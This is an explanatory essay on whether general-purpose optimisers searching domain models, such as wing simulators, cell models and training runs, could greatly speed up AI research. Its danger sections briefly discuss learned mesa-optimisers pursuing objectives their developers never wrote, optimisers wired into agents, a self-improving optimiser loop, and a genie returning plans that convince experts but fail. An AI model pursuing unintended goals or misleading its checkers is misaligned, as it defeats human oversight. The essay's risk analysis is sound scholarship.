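# Whether general-purpose optimisers could speed up AI research when applied to models of specific domains

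## What a general-purpose optimiser and a domain model are

A general-purpose optimiser is a method, normally a computer program, that takes any formally stated objective and returns an input that scores highly on it. The same method can design a wing, lay out a chip or choose the settings for training a neural network. The user must supply both the objective and a *domain model*, which is a formal representation of one part of the world, such as a simulator of air flow or a set of equations for a living cell.

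Such methods matter to AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, because they look suited to much of AI research and development (AI R&D). Researchers try one candidate after another to find, for example, the fastest program or the network design that learns most from a fixed amount of computing. If a strong optimiser could take over that search, AI systems might improve much faster than they do now, and systems able to do large-scale harm might arrive sooner. People who have thought about this disagree on how much time it would save, and on whether a program that only returns high-scoring inputs could itself be dangerous. Both arguments use a few terms that are easiest to understand through the design of an aircraft wing, where nobody would think the software has ambitions.

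### A wing in a fluid simulator

People first decide what may vary. A tutorial for DAFoam, a software package for aerodynamic design, uses the Common Research Model, a wing that researchers share as a test case. The designers surround the wing with a lattice of control points, and moving a point bends the nearby surface. In the tutorial, 192 points can move along one axis, the wing can twist at seven places, and the angle at which it meets the air can change, which makes 200 numbers in total. Each setting of those numbers is a candidate wing, and the set of all candidates is the *search space*. If no setting produces a wing with a folded tip, the search cannot find one.

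People also write the *objective*, the function that gives each candidate a score, which the optimiser tries to maximise. In the tutorial, the objective is the negative of the drag coefficient, a measure of air resistance, so less drag scores higher. A thin flat sliver has little drag but cannot carry an aeroplane, so the tutorial also fixes the lift coefficient at 0.5 and limits the wing's volume, thickness and edges, with 768 constraints in all.

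Some designers fold the constraint into the score itself. For the wing of a business aircraft, *Parameterization adaption for 3D shape optimization in aerodynamics* (2015) uses a single formula, in which D and L are the drag and lift of the candidate and D₀ and L₀ those of the starting shape:

J = D/D₀ + 10,000 × max(0, 0.999 − L/L₀)

Here a lower J is better, so the score in the sense above is −J. The starting wing has J = 1. A candidate with 10 per cent less drag and the same lift has J = 0.9. A candidate with 20 per cent less drag and 1 per cent less lift has J = 0.8 plus a penalty of 90, which makes it far worse than the starting wing. Someone had to choose the factor of 10,000 and the tolerance of 0.1 per cent by judging what a business aircraft can put up with, because a search would not have discovered them.

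The *evaluator* is the program or experiment that computes a candidate's score. For the wing, it is a flow solver, which divides the space around the shape into small cells (about 579,000 in the DAFoam tutorial), solves approximate equations for the air in each, and adds up the forces on the surface. The domain model is the simulated wing and the simulated air around it, and the evaluator runs that model to get the score.

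The optimiser then proposes a setting of the parameters, receives a score, and proposes another. In practice it is a separate piece of software from the model. For example, *OptiWing3D* (2025), which presents a dataset of optimised wings, uses pyGeo and IDWarp to handle the shape and the mesh of cells around it, ADflow to simulate the air, and a general routine named SLSQP to search for better designs. SLSQP contains nothing about wings or air and would run just as well on a suitable model of a chemical plant.

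How quickly the search goes depends a good deal on what people have built into the domain model. Finding out how drag responds to each of the 200 numbers by changing them one at a time takes 201 simulations at every step, one for the current shape and one for each change. *Eilmer* (2022), which describes a solver for very fast flows, explains the usual alternative, an adjoint method. This is a piece of mathematics inside the flow solver that calculates how drag responds to every design variable from one simulation, however many variables there are. Lyu, Kenway and Martins, in *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Investigations of the Common Research Model Wing Benchmark*, paired an adjoint method with gradient-based search on this same wing. Most of the saving comes from the solver, which experts in fluid dynamics had to write.

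When the search stops, designers inspect the result to see where the shape changed and whether the change makes physical sense. In *OptiWing3D*, most of the change was in the last fifth of the span, near the tip. A strange bulge may be a discovery, or it may mean that someone forgot a constraint, in which case the designers amend the score and search again.

Finally, people build the wing, or a scale model of it, and test it in a wind tunnel and then in flight, because the simulator is only approximate. Simulating every eddy in the air would take far too much computing, so solvers use simplified models of turbulence. Several such models are in use, and none matches real air exactly. *Rapid Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Under Parametric and Turbulence Model Uncertainty* (2021) treats the choice among five of them as a source of uncertainty in the design and assigns each an equal probability.

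Simulated drag is therefore a *proxy score*, meaning that it usually tracks the quantity people want, here the drag of the finished wing, but can differ from it. An *exact score* measures the wanted quantity itself. A program that checks a mathematical proof gives an exact score, as does a clock that times a piece of correct code, if people want code that runs fast on that machine. Whether a score is exact depends on what people want to know as much as on what the score measures. Lyu and colleagues wanted a standard problem on which researchers could compare their results. Simulated drag is exact for someone who only wants to know which search method reaches the lowest drag in a given simulator, but it is a proxy for someone who wants to build an aeroplane.

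In AI research, the candidate might be a recipe for training a large model, the domain model a small training run, and the score the small model's error at the end of that run. That error is a proxy for how well the large model would do, and the large training run corresponds to the test flight.

### The same steps with a cell

A thought experiment published online in August 2013 applies these steps to a harder problem, curing cancer. It was a reply to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a genie that grants wishes too literally. The best-known example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which a man uses a device to try to get his mother out of a burning building. He defines success by her distance from the building's centre, which an explosion would also increase.

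In the reply's example, typing "cure cancer" into a powerful optimiser would produce an error message, because the words define neither a search space nor a score. People would first have to write a biochemical model of healthy cells and cancer cells. The model would be crude, because cells are complicated and computing power is limited. The parameters would be the chemicals that enter the model. The score would be the fraction of model cancer cells that the chemicals badly disrupt, multiplied by the fraction of healthy model cells that they leave alone.

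Because the score multiplies the fraction of cancer cells disrupted by the fraction of healthy cells spared, a drug must do both to score well. A poison that destroys every cell scores 1 × 0 = 0, and doing nothing scores 0 × 1 = 0. A drug that disrupts 90 per cent of the cancer cells and spares 95 per cent of the healthy ones scores 0.855. The model contains only cells, chemicals and a scoring rule, so the familiar story in which a machine cures cancer by killing all the patients could not happen in it. A bad answer would be a chemical that works in the model but fails in the body, or one that harms an organ the model leaves out.

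In the discussion that followed, the author simplified the optimiser to a programming interface. A user supplies a data type, which describes what a candidate consists of, and a function that assigns each candidate a number, and the routine returns the candidate with the largest number. The author ruled out absurd requests, such as an exact simulation of the universe that includes the computer running the routine, and later added a parameter between 0 and 1 for how hard the routine searches. The original text also included two uses directly relevant to AI research. People could use the optimiser to improve the domain model, by searching for the settings of a chemistry package that work best, or to look for better algorithms, including better optimisers. Commenters questioned whether search was the hard part of curing cancer, and whether everyone would limit themselves to models this narrow.

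### Opt, an idealised optimiser

The 2013 routine is loosely specified: nobody says how good its answers are or what they cost. Paul Christiano (2019), in *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, gives a cleaner version. Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and he wanted an optimiser simple enough to reason about mathematically. He imagines a magic box named Opt. The box takes a program U that assigns a real number to every string of n bits (a bit being a 0 or a 1), and it returns the string x for which U(x) is largest:

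Opt(U) = argmaxₓ U(x)

The cost is n times the cost of evaluating U once.

There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and brute force scores every one. With n = 60, Opt needs 60 evaluations, while brute force needs about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. At one second per evaluation, Opt finishes in a minute and brute force in about 37 billion years. The gap grows quickly with n. If each of the wing's 200 numbers takes ten bits to write down, a candidate is a string of 2,000 bits. Opt would find the best candidate with 2,000 simulations, while brute force would need more than 10⁶⁰⁰.

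No known method does this in general. If U gives 1 to a single secret string and 0 to all the rest, a method that can only submit strings and see their scores has to try about half of them on average, because each failure rules out only the string it tried. Opt also receives the program U, so it could study the code and find a shortcut. But U can encode any logical puzzle, with a score of 1 for an answer that meets every condition and 0 otherwise. Opt would then quickly solve every problem whose answers are quick to check. Computer scientists call this class of problems NP, and most of them doubt that any fast general method for it exists. Wei Dai, a regular participant in these discussions, pointed out under Christiano's post that the worst case takes 2ⁿ evaluations. Christiano agreed, and said that anyone who reasons about Opt has to assume the box works without asking how.

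Opt is still useful as an upper limit because it separates the difficulty of searching from every other difficulty. For the wing problem, it returns the wing that scores best in the simulator. If the simulator models turbulence incorrectly, that wing may not be the best in real air, because even a perfect search doesn't correct errors in a proxy score.

### Methods that exist

Real optimisers approximate Opt on problems with some helpful structure. Gradient descent calculates how the score changes with each parameter, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to improve it. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of the better ones and discards the worse ones. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical estimate to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next candidate to test, which is useful when each test takes a lot of time or resources. Constraint solvers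 take a list of conditions and, when a partial choice breaks one, rule out every candidate that includes that choice. Language models can propose changes to a program or another text. *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the user supplies an evaluator and usually a starting text, and the model suggests revisions based on the score and any error messages.

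None of these methods is general in the way that Opt is. Gradient descent needs a score that changes smoothly, and it can stop at a candidate that is better than its neighbours but worse than a more distant one. Evolutionary search works only if partly good candidates lead towards good ones. Bayesian optimisation tends to struggle when there are very many parameters. Designers choose a method to suit what the domain model provides. For example, *Derivative-free optimization is competitive for aerodynamic design optimization in moderate dimensions* (2025) recommends methods that use no slopes for wing problems where adjoint slopes are unavailable or unreliable. Agrawal and colleagues make the broadest claim to generality, since almost anything people design can be written as text. They report that one system matches or beats specialised tools in six different domains, though each domain still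 needed its own evaluator.

### Speed and danger

The debate is about both how much an optimiser would speed up research and how dangerous it would be. The speed-up from faster searching depends on how much of researchers' time goes into searching, and how much into writing models, deciding on scores and waiting for physical experiments or long training runs. The danger is a separate question, because an optimiser that poses little danger could save years of work, while one that saves very little time could still help somebody overcome the last obstacle to building a system that should not exist.

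A *dangerous capability* is an AI system's ability to do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as carrying out cyber attacks, developing weapons or conducting unsupervised AI R&D. The term covers what a system could do if someone directed it to or if it acted unprompted, however likely either is. AI R&D is included because a system that improves AI systems without supervision could produce the other abilities faster than people can check for them.

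The danger might lie in the optimiser or in what people make with it. A wing optimiser is a *tool*, which returns an answer for people to use. An *agent* chooses actions and carries them out to bring about some outcome. Christiano sketches how somebody could build an agent by using Opt twice, first to find a program that predicts the data from a set of sensors, then to find a way of acting that earns a high reward according to those predictions. An agent could also arise without anyone intending it. A search over wing shapes can only return a wing, but a search over programs can return a program that itself optimises towards an objective its developers did not write. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) analyse trained models that are themselves optimisers in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and call this mesa-optimisation.

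People who expect a large speed-up argue that much of AI R&D already consists of searching a defined space for a high score, and that better optimisers would help find still better ones. Critics reply that search is seldom the bottleneck, because people must first build a faithful model and write down a score worth maximising. People also disagree about how dangerous such optimisers are. Some think an optimiser inside a domain model remains a tool, since a high score in a simulator changes nothing outside it until people act on the answer. Others expect somebody to give a strong optimiser a model of the wider world and connect its answers to real actions, which would make the whole system an agent. A third group sees the danger in the AI systems that people would build sooner with the optimiser's help, whether or not the optimiser itself does more than return answers.

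## The case that a strong optimiser would speed up AI research greatly

Much of the daily work of AI research already looks like the wing problem. A kernel, for example, is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular chip. An engineer writing one tries several ways of dividing up the work and times each of them. Someone choosing a network's architecture trains a few small versions and compares their errors. People choose the mix of training data and the layout of the next chip in much the same way.

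People who expect a large speed-up argue that many problems in AI research are searches for high-scoring candidates. A better general search method could therefore improve both kernels and chip layouts, along with anything else that can be scored, whereas an idea specific to kernels would improve only kernels. Faster chips and kernels would then speed up later searches, though how far these gains would compound is a separate calculation. The optimiser would not need goals of its own, because researchers would supply the objectives.

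Complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much computing a problem takes, gives a reason to think one method could serve so many purposes. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that a problem called satisfiability is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose answers are quick to check. Satisfiability is the problem of finding values for yes-or-no variables that meet every condition on a list. People can rewrite questions such as "is there a layout of this chip with less than ten metres of wire?" and "does this theorem have a proof shorter than a hundred pages?" as lists of this kind. A fast method for satisfiability would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Computer scientists write this possibility as P = NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power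 of the problem's length.

Engineers already use a weaker version of the same method. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (2021) describes how people often translate a hard problem into satisfiability, or into a system of equations in which some variables must be whole numbers, and then run one of the best existing solvers on it. Those solvers can often handle tens of thousands of variables and hundreds of thousands of conditions.

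### Learning as a search for a short program

An efficient solver for NP problems would help with learning as well as with tuning settings, because learning is also a search for a solution that can be checked quickly. *P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017), a survey of the problem, includes a neural network among its opening examples. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have an astronomical number of possible combinations of values, but a program can quickly check whether any one combination classifies a set of test images correctly.

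The theoretical version searches over all circuits, meaning all arrangements of simple logic gates, instead of fixing the network in advance. Given a table of data, a researcher could ask a solver whether any circuit with at most a million gates reproduces it. Such a circuit can be checked quickly by running it and comparing its output with the table, so the question is in NP. If the answer is yes, the researcher can ask again with half a million gates, and keep halving the range of possible sizes. About twenty questions are enough to find the smallest size that works, and the solver then supplies the circuit.

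The smallest circuit is interesting because it is too small to memorise its data. A large program could reproduce the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and its next hundred terms by storing every number. The shortest program adds the last two terms to get the next, so it also predicts terms it wasn't given.

A counting argument makes this more general. Suppose the data consist of 100,000 cases, drawn independently from the same source as the cases the program will later predict. A program that gets at least 1 per cent of such cases wrong will fit all 100,000 with a probability of at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁷. There are only about 2 × 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits or fewer, so the chance that any program that inaccurate fits the data is below 10⁻¹³⁵. A program of that length that fits the data is therefore almost certainly right more than 99 per cent of the time. The guarantee disappears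 at 2,000 bits, because there are about 10⁶⁰² programs, enough for some bad ones to fit by luck. It also disappears if the new cases come from a different source.

Aaronson described what such a solver might do in a passage that a contributor quotes in *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?*, an online discussion named after the standard form of satisfiability. People could find the smallest circuits that output a table of stock prices, the human genome or the complete works of Shakespeare. They might then make a fortune or generate a 38th play, he reasoned, because "that which we can compress we can understand". Another contributor was less sure. A number sequence may have a simple rule behind it, but nobody knows whether the smallest circuit for Shakespeare would teach anyone anything. The stock market probably has some regularities, but they would vanish once several traders had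 the same solver.

A strong optimiser could replace much of the training of AI models. Developers would give it the data, and it would find the smallest program that predicts them. At present, people fix most of a network's structure in advance and training adjusts only the weights, so the result is very unlikely to be the smallest circuit that would do the job. Fortnow expects that minimum-size models would cope better with unfamiliar cases, but says nobody can test this.

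Fortnow also argues that machine learning already delivers part of what P = NP would bring. In 2009 he predicted that if P = NP, computers would learn by finding the smallest program consistent with the data, and that recognising images and translating languages would become trivial. Twelve years later, phones did both tolerably well, although nobody had proved that P = NP. He called the world people seemed to be entering "Optiland", where they get many of the advantages of P = NP but keep the secret codes that a fast method for NP would break. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), he goes further and credits AI and other advances with delivering most of the good consequences of P = NP.

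This is decent evidence that approximate search can achieve a lot. It also slightly weakens the case for a great speed-up, because the gains machine learning has already delivered don't count towards a future one. Further gains depend on the gap between today's methods and much better ones, which nobody has measured.

Even a perfect solver would automate only part of research. Aaronson points out that P = NP concerns creative work whose results a program can quickly verify. To get new symphonies of Mozart's quality, somebody would first have to write a program that recognises them. The solver might help by fitting a network to the recorded preferences of hundreds of experts, but mathematics can't settle how accurately that network would identify such symphonies. In AI research, a program can recognise a faster kernel by timing it, but nobody has a program that reliably recognises a promising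 research question.

Aaronson's blog post *The NP genie* (2018) relaxes the condition by letting people do the checking. He imagines a genie that answers only by pointing to evidence that any competent person could examine. One commenter wanted to ask it for a kind of advanced AI whose good behaviour people could verify. Another pointed out that people are poor checkers. If asked for a plan to stop climate change that experts will find convincing, the genie could return one that convinces them but doesn't work.

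### Whether any such solver could exist

In one sense computer scientists have had an unbeatable solver since 1973, when Leonid Levin, who arrived at the P versus NP question independently of Cook, described universal search. It runs every possible program side by side. A program of ℓ bits gets a share of about 2^−ℓ of the computer's time, so shorter programs advance faster. Whenever a program prints a candidate answer, the evaluator checks it, and the search stops at the first one that passes. If some program of ℓ bits can find an answer in t steps, checking included, universal search finds one in roughly

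2^ℓ × t steps.

The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program and stays the same as the problem grows. So if any fast program for satisfiability exists, universal search is already a fast method in the theorist's sense, even though nobody knows which program that is. In practice, the factor makes universal search unusable, even for programs much shorter than most useful ones. For a program of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of code, the factor is roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰. If that program takes a microsecond to run, universal search takes about 40 million billion years.

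A practical method could improve on Levin's factor, which arises because the search uses no information about programs except their length. If a language model trained on human code gives the right program a one-in-a-million probability, sampling from the model will find it after about a million tries on average, however long the program is. This is the best theoretical argument for LLM-driven evolutionary search, in which a language model proposes changed programs and an evaluator scores them. The argument depends on the model giving a reasonable probability to programs that nobody has written yet, which it may not do.

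Critics answer that there is no reason to expect a fast solver. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method is fast on every problem. Aaronson observes in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) that the known methods for satisfiability solve some puzzles quickly but easily get stuck on others. Even a quantum computer would need about 2^(n/2) tries to find a string of n bits by blind guessing, so a fast method would have to exploit the puzzle's structure.

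The objection applies to learning in particular. Fortnow cites a 1994 result by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant, which showed that anyone who could find the smallest circuit for a set of data, or even the smallest neural network with a limited number of layers, could use this to factor large numbers and so break widely used codes. Perfect learning is therefore at least as hard as code-breaking, and machine learning has made little progress on code-breaking.

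Supporters reply that cryptographers choose problems because they are hard, whereas most problems in nature and industry aren't selected for difficulty. Fortnow's example is a walking tour of 49,687 British pubs. Finding the shortest route through a list of places is a standard hard problem, and this tour has about 3 followed by 211,761 zeros possible routes. Bill Cook and colleagues nevertheless found a route of about 63,740 kilometres and proved that none is shorter.

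Aaronson's 2005 paper also tests an old story among computer scientists, that soap film stretched between pegs settles into the shortest network joining them. Finding that network is another hard problem. Aaronson tried it with glass plates, copper rods and liquid soap. With three or four pegs, the film usually formed the shortest network. With more, it often formed a longer one, and sometimes it failed to connect all the pegs. Proteins also settle into low-energy shapes, and they do so reliably, probably because evolution favoured the ones that don't get stuck. Aaronson expects that a protein engineered to encode a hard satisfiability puzzle would not settle so reliably.

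In *NP-complete Problems and Physics* (2019), Aaronson recalls that for each practical person who finds it obvious that "in real life" P ≠ NP, he meets another who finds the opposite obvious, often because satisfiability solvers work so well. His 2017 survey suggests one reason to distrust the second view. People rarely attempt searches they know to be hopeless, so their successes come from a biased sample. The same bias could hide some of the benefit of a better optimiser, since researchers may have stopped posing the problems it would help with most.

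A proof that P ≠ NP would not settle the question either. Fortnow doesn't expect one in his lifetime, from people or machines, and it would only show how the number of operations needed grows as problems get longer. *Reasons to care* (2013), a defence of the field, identifies the next task after a proof as estimating how many operations satisfiability takes at each length. Aaronson notes that robots bent on defeating humanity wouldn't need to solve every NP problem quickly, only to have better rules of thumb than people do. An optimiser for AI research would likewise only need to improve on people's rules of thumb.

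The hardness objection therefore rules out a perfect solver that needs little compute, but it does not rule out a much better searcher. However, if solvers succeed by exploiting the specific structure of pub tours or of circuits, an advance on one may not help with the other. That makes it harder to argue that a better optimiser would help in every domain at once.

### Optimisers that improve optimisers

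Search methods are programs, so an optimiser that can search for programs could also search for better search methods. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* (2012), an online essay by jacobt, describes a loop for doing this. People first write a varied set of sample problems, each with its own evaluator. One problem gives six numbers (4, 5, −3, −5, −6 and 9) and asks for some that add up to zero, such as 4 + 5 − 3 − 6. A correct answer earns 1 point, minus a millionth of a point for each step of computing, so an optimiser that succeeds after 200,000 steps scores 0.8.

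An optimiser's score is its average over the whole set, minus a penalty for the length of its code. Without that penalty, the winner could simply store the best known answers. People write the first optimiser, then give it one more problem: writing an optimiser with a higher score. If it succeeds, the new version replaces the old one and takes on the same task. If it fails, the penalty per step halves, so it gets twice as long on the next attempt.

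This loop contains only puzzles and code. jacobt wanted to keep people, power stations and computer networks out of it for safety, and hoped that the result would go on to prove theorems, predict how proteins fold and design better chips for itself to run on.

A sceptic also supports the claim that an optimiser could improve itself in this way. In the discussion below *Using computers to find a cure*, the 2013 thought experiment about cancer, Wei Dai asked how AI would achieve complicated goals in the real world. The author replied that the optimiser "can self improve without an actual world model", and would do so much more effectively than with one. A detailed model of the world takes a lot of computing, and much of the improvement in a search comes from ruling out candidates early. The author still insisted that nobody can just tell a program to improve. Someone has to define improvement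 first, as jacobt did with the sample problems.

This concession is important because it separates two claims that are often made together. A person can entirely reject the claim that a machine would plot to gain power and still expect optimisers to get rapidly better at optimising.

It is unclear how quickly the optimiser would improve. One of jacobt's critics objected that a search which accepts only immediate improvements will get stuck. jacobt replied that the optimiser would eventually find any better version, by brute force if necessary, but agreed that the speed was an open question. Levin's factor shows that a guarantee of eventual success has little practical value. Another critic thought that the machine-learning techniques of the time could not drive such a loop at all. The sample problems are also hard to choose. Small puzzles take little compute to score, but an optimiser that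 excels at them may be no better at AI research, while including real training runs would make every round compute-intensive.

### Many services and many users

Several AI systems working together could improve AI, as Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects the future to contain large numbers of narrow services, each far better than people at its own job. A translation service, for example, would translate superbly and have no other goal. AI R&D would be divided in the same way, perhaps with one service proposing architectures, another writing kernels and another checking results. Together they could automate research without any part of the system pursuing a goal in the world.

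Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a more cautious Drexler. On Alexander's reading, services would solve particular research problems, and human researchers would still have to apply the answers and build the next system. Developers could in theory automate every part, but that would be an odd project that "wouldn't be anybody's first choice". This is a forecast about what developers will want, so it doesn't limit what the services could do. Alexander doubted that services would always be enough, because some jobs, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to need broad knowledge. Drexler answered that a system with broad knowledge could still be a service.

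In Drexler's picture, the speed-up argument requires only a good optimiser that does many separate jobs well when given many different objectives, rather than an artificial scientist.

In the 2013 discussion, Wei Dai focused more on who would set the objectives. He asked whether everyone with access to a self-improved optimiser would be as careful as the author assumed. He argued that a lathe can injure only its user, whereas this tool could let its users take over the world, through economic competition if not by killing everyone, and use what they gained for purposes he would consider pointless.

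The author compared reckless use of an optimiser to a surgeon going for the tonsils from the wrong end of the patient. Such use is difficult and useless as well as dangerous, so avoiding it takes no great care. Better optimisers might also reduce other dangers, and anyone can invent a story in which a technology ends in disaster. Wei Dai asked whether someone might be tempted to join model-building and optimisation in a closed loop. The author thought such systems would come late and add nothing to what the separate tools could already do.

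The author's reply is about a typical user, but Wei Dai was worried about the least careful one. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups have the optimiser and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of using it disastrously. If their chances are independent, the probability that all of them avoid disaster for a year is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. The reply works only if the chance per group is very small or very few groups have access.

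A commenter on jacobt's proposal similarly argued that such an optimiser would make it easy to build a system that pursues goals in the world (Christiano's two uses of Opt are one way to do this), so the situation would be stable only while a very cautious project kept a monopoly. jacobt had already named malicious use as the biggest danger. Publishing the code would bring the fastest progress, since anyone could contribute improvements, but it would also give criminals the optimiser, and he had no way to get that speed without the risk.

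### The price of a perfect search

Suppose researchers had Opt, Christiano's imaginary box, and wanted the best training program that fits into 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of code. Opt needs one evaluation per bit, so the search would take only 10,000 evaluations, but each evaluation would mean running the program to train a model.

If a trial run takes 10²¹ operations, the search takes 10²⁵. A frontier run, meaning one of the largest that developers attempt, might take 5 × 10²⁶, so the search would use only 2 per cent as much compute, which is very little for finding the best training program of that length. If each trial is itself a frontier run, the search takes 5 × 10³⁰ operations, as many as 10,000 frontier runs, which nobody could afford.

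For the search to use no more compute than one frontier run, each trial can use at most a ten-thousandth of that run's compute, or 5 × 10²² operations. For a program of a million bits, the limit falls to 5 × 10²⁰. Even a perfect search therefore needs a domain model of training that takes little compute to run, and its value depends on whether small runs predict large ones.

Opt would also be a very inefficient way to set a network's weights. A small language model might have a billion weights of 16 bits each and 20 billion tokens (fragments of words) of training text. By a common rule of thumb, running the model takes 2 operations per weight per token, and training it takes 6. One pass through the text with gradient descent therefore takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Opt would need 16 billion evaluations at 4 × 10¹⁹ operations each, or 6.4 × 10²⁹ in all, which is more than a thousand frontier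 training runs use.

Each pass of gradient descent shows how the score responds to every weight at once, whereas Opt needs a full evaluation for each bit. The adjoint method was so useful for wings because it has the same advantage as gradient descent. Opt would find the best possible weights rather than just good ones, but it would need about five billion times as much computation. A strong optimiser is most useful where nobody can calculate gradients, as with program code, architectures and chip layouts, and where a candidate can be described in few bits.

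A different limit concerns what people can ask for. Engineers often want the design whose worst case is best, such as a training method whose models behave acceptably on every input, including the most awkward one. If S(d, c) is the score of design d under condition c, they want the design that gives

max over d of [ min over c of S(d, c) ].

A single call to Opt can find the condition under which a given design does worst. But to search over designs, each design's score must already reflect its worst case, so the program given to Opt would itself have to call Opt. A commenter under Christiano's post pointed out that this isn't allowed, because the function Opt receives must be an ordinary program. If a condition takes 60 bits to describe, an ordinary program that checks every condition by brute force needs about 10¹⁸ trials per design.

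There are partial ways round this. The commenter suggested finding a design by any means, searching for an input on which it behaves badly, and not running it if the search finds one. Designers could also add each bad condition to the test set and ask for a new design, though there is no general guarantee that this would take only a few rounds. Someone who had an actual algorithm that needed as little computation as Opt, rather than a sealed box, could write it into the score, and the search would then take 10,000 × 60 = 600,000 trials. Each further nested "for every" would multiply the computation again.

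Chess has dozens of these layers, because a good move for White must survive every reply by Black, White must be able to answer each of those replies, and so on to the end of the game. Fortnow uses chess to show that even P = NP might not give a perfect player. Yet AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind developed in 2017, learned to beat any human by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. It never had to establish that its moves hold up against every possible reply. A program can win at chess without that guarantee, but someone who needs a model that never misbehaves would need a guarantee of this kind.

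## The case that models and objectives, not search, set the pace

Every argument for a large speed-up assumes that somebody has already written down a search space, a domain model and a score. Sceptics think researchers spend most of their effort getting to that point, so a faster search would save them little. They can accept that strong optimisers are possible. A biologist with Opt, Christiano's hypothetical perfect search box, would still have to write a program that describes what a drug is and how a cell responds to it.

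### Where the candidates come from

One commenter under *Using computers to find a cure* thought the cancer example confused optimisation with hypothesis generation. An optimiser picks the best of the hypotheses people already have. People have no good hypotheses about cancer and need to invent some, and the commenter thought optimisers were useless for that, however powerful. Defining a search space doesn't solve the problem, because a space that is too narrow excludes the best answer, and the search never reaches it in a space that is too wide.

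Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical for chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, as the chains get longer. There are 20 standard amino acids, so there are about 10¹³ possible chains of ten, and a computer that scores a million chains a second could get through them in four months. But that search would miss a drug that is a chain of 20. There are about 10²⁶ chains of that length, and the same computer would need more than three trillion years to score them all.

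The thought experiment's author replied that finding the most plausible hypotheses that fit the data is also an optimisation problem. The author added that evolution, a messy optimiser, has already made progress on cancer by cutting the cancer rate per cell in whales to a minuscule fraction of the human rate. The commenter answered that evolution's hypotheses come from mutation and sexual reproduction, neither of which is an optimiser. People can describe inventing a hypothesis as moving through a space of hypotheses, but the commenter didn't find that description helpful here.

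Much of this disagreement is about what counts as optimisation. Every search method has one part that proposes candidates and another that scores them. The commenter counts only the scoring, while the author counts both. The author is right that proposing can be mechanical, since mutation involves no insight. But the quality of the proposals decides whether a search ever finishes, as the commenter argues, and evolution had enormous populations and hundreds of millions of years to make up for poor ones.

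The two halves of the commenter's dilemma also differ in kind, because more search can overcome a space that is too wide but not one that is too narrow. Opt would find the best chain of 20 amino acids in about 90 evaluations, because such a chain takes only about 87 bits to write down. But if the cure is an engineered virus, or a change in the timing of existing drugs, even Opt won't find it among chains of amino acids.

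Language models have since changed this argument considerably. A model trained on large amounts of chemistry or code can propose candidates as ordinary text. Designers can therefore let the search space include anything a person could write down, and rely on the model to concentrate its tries on the plausible parts. In 2013, the commenter cited IBM's question-answering system Watson, which had not produced a cure for cancer, as evidence that software is very bad at generating hypotheses, but that example is much less convincing now.

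A weaker version of the objection still holds. Suppose a model writes 1,000 hypotheses overnight and ten of them are true. A laboratory that tests one a week, in random order, will take 91 weeks on average to reach the first true one. Writing the list faster would not shorten this wait. A higher share of true hypotheses would, and so would a quick and reliable way to rank them, but ranking them requires a score that works, which somebody has to find.

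### Knowledge or computing power

The same two people disagreed about why a good model of a cell is so hard to write. The author held that scientists already understand chemistry well but lack computers large enough, or methods efficient enough, to calculate what it implies for something as complicated as a cell. The commenter thought that scientists lacked knowledge and gave protein structure as an example, but the author drew the opposite conclusion from the same example.

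A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) recounts that researchers determined the first protein structures with X-rays in the 1950s, and that the biochemist Christian Anfinsen later asserted that each sequence of amino acids adopts a specific shape. The author similarly holds that the laws of physics, the protein's formula and the surrounding solution fix the shape, leaving only a calculation that needs a great deal of computing power. On that view, bigger and better physical simulations should have solved the problem of predicting the shape.

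Since 1994, a contest named CASP has tracked progress in predicting protein structures. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, a review of the field, describes how it works. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins unlike any with a known structure and try to predict their shapes, while other groups determine those shapes by experiment. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. Some entrants built their models from physical and chemical principles, and others worked from the known structures of related proteins. From the mid-1990s until 2016, accuracy improved slowly, and entrants could not predict the structures of the difficult proteins.

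Protein structure prediction improved greatly in 2018 and especially in 2020, when DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the contest. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe the system in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. According to *Where to From Here?*, a commentary on the field, AlphaFold 2's predictions were about as accurate as experiments for roughly 70 per cent of the contest's proteins. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 overall and the runner-up 92.1.

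AlphaFold 2 is a neural network, not a simulation of a chain as it folds. Its developers trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures, which then held more than 170,000 entries, according to the review *Structural biology*. The review also mentions critics who object that the predictions rest on statistics and not on physical and chemical principles. In addition, the network compares the sequences of related proteins. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded shape.

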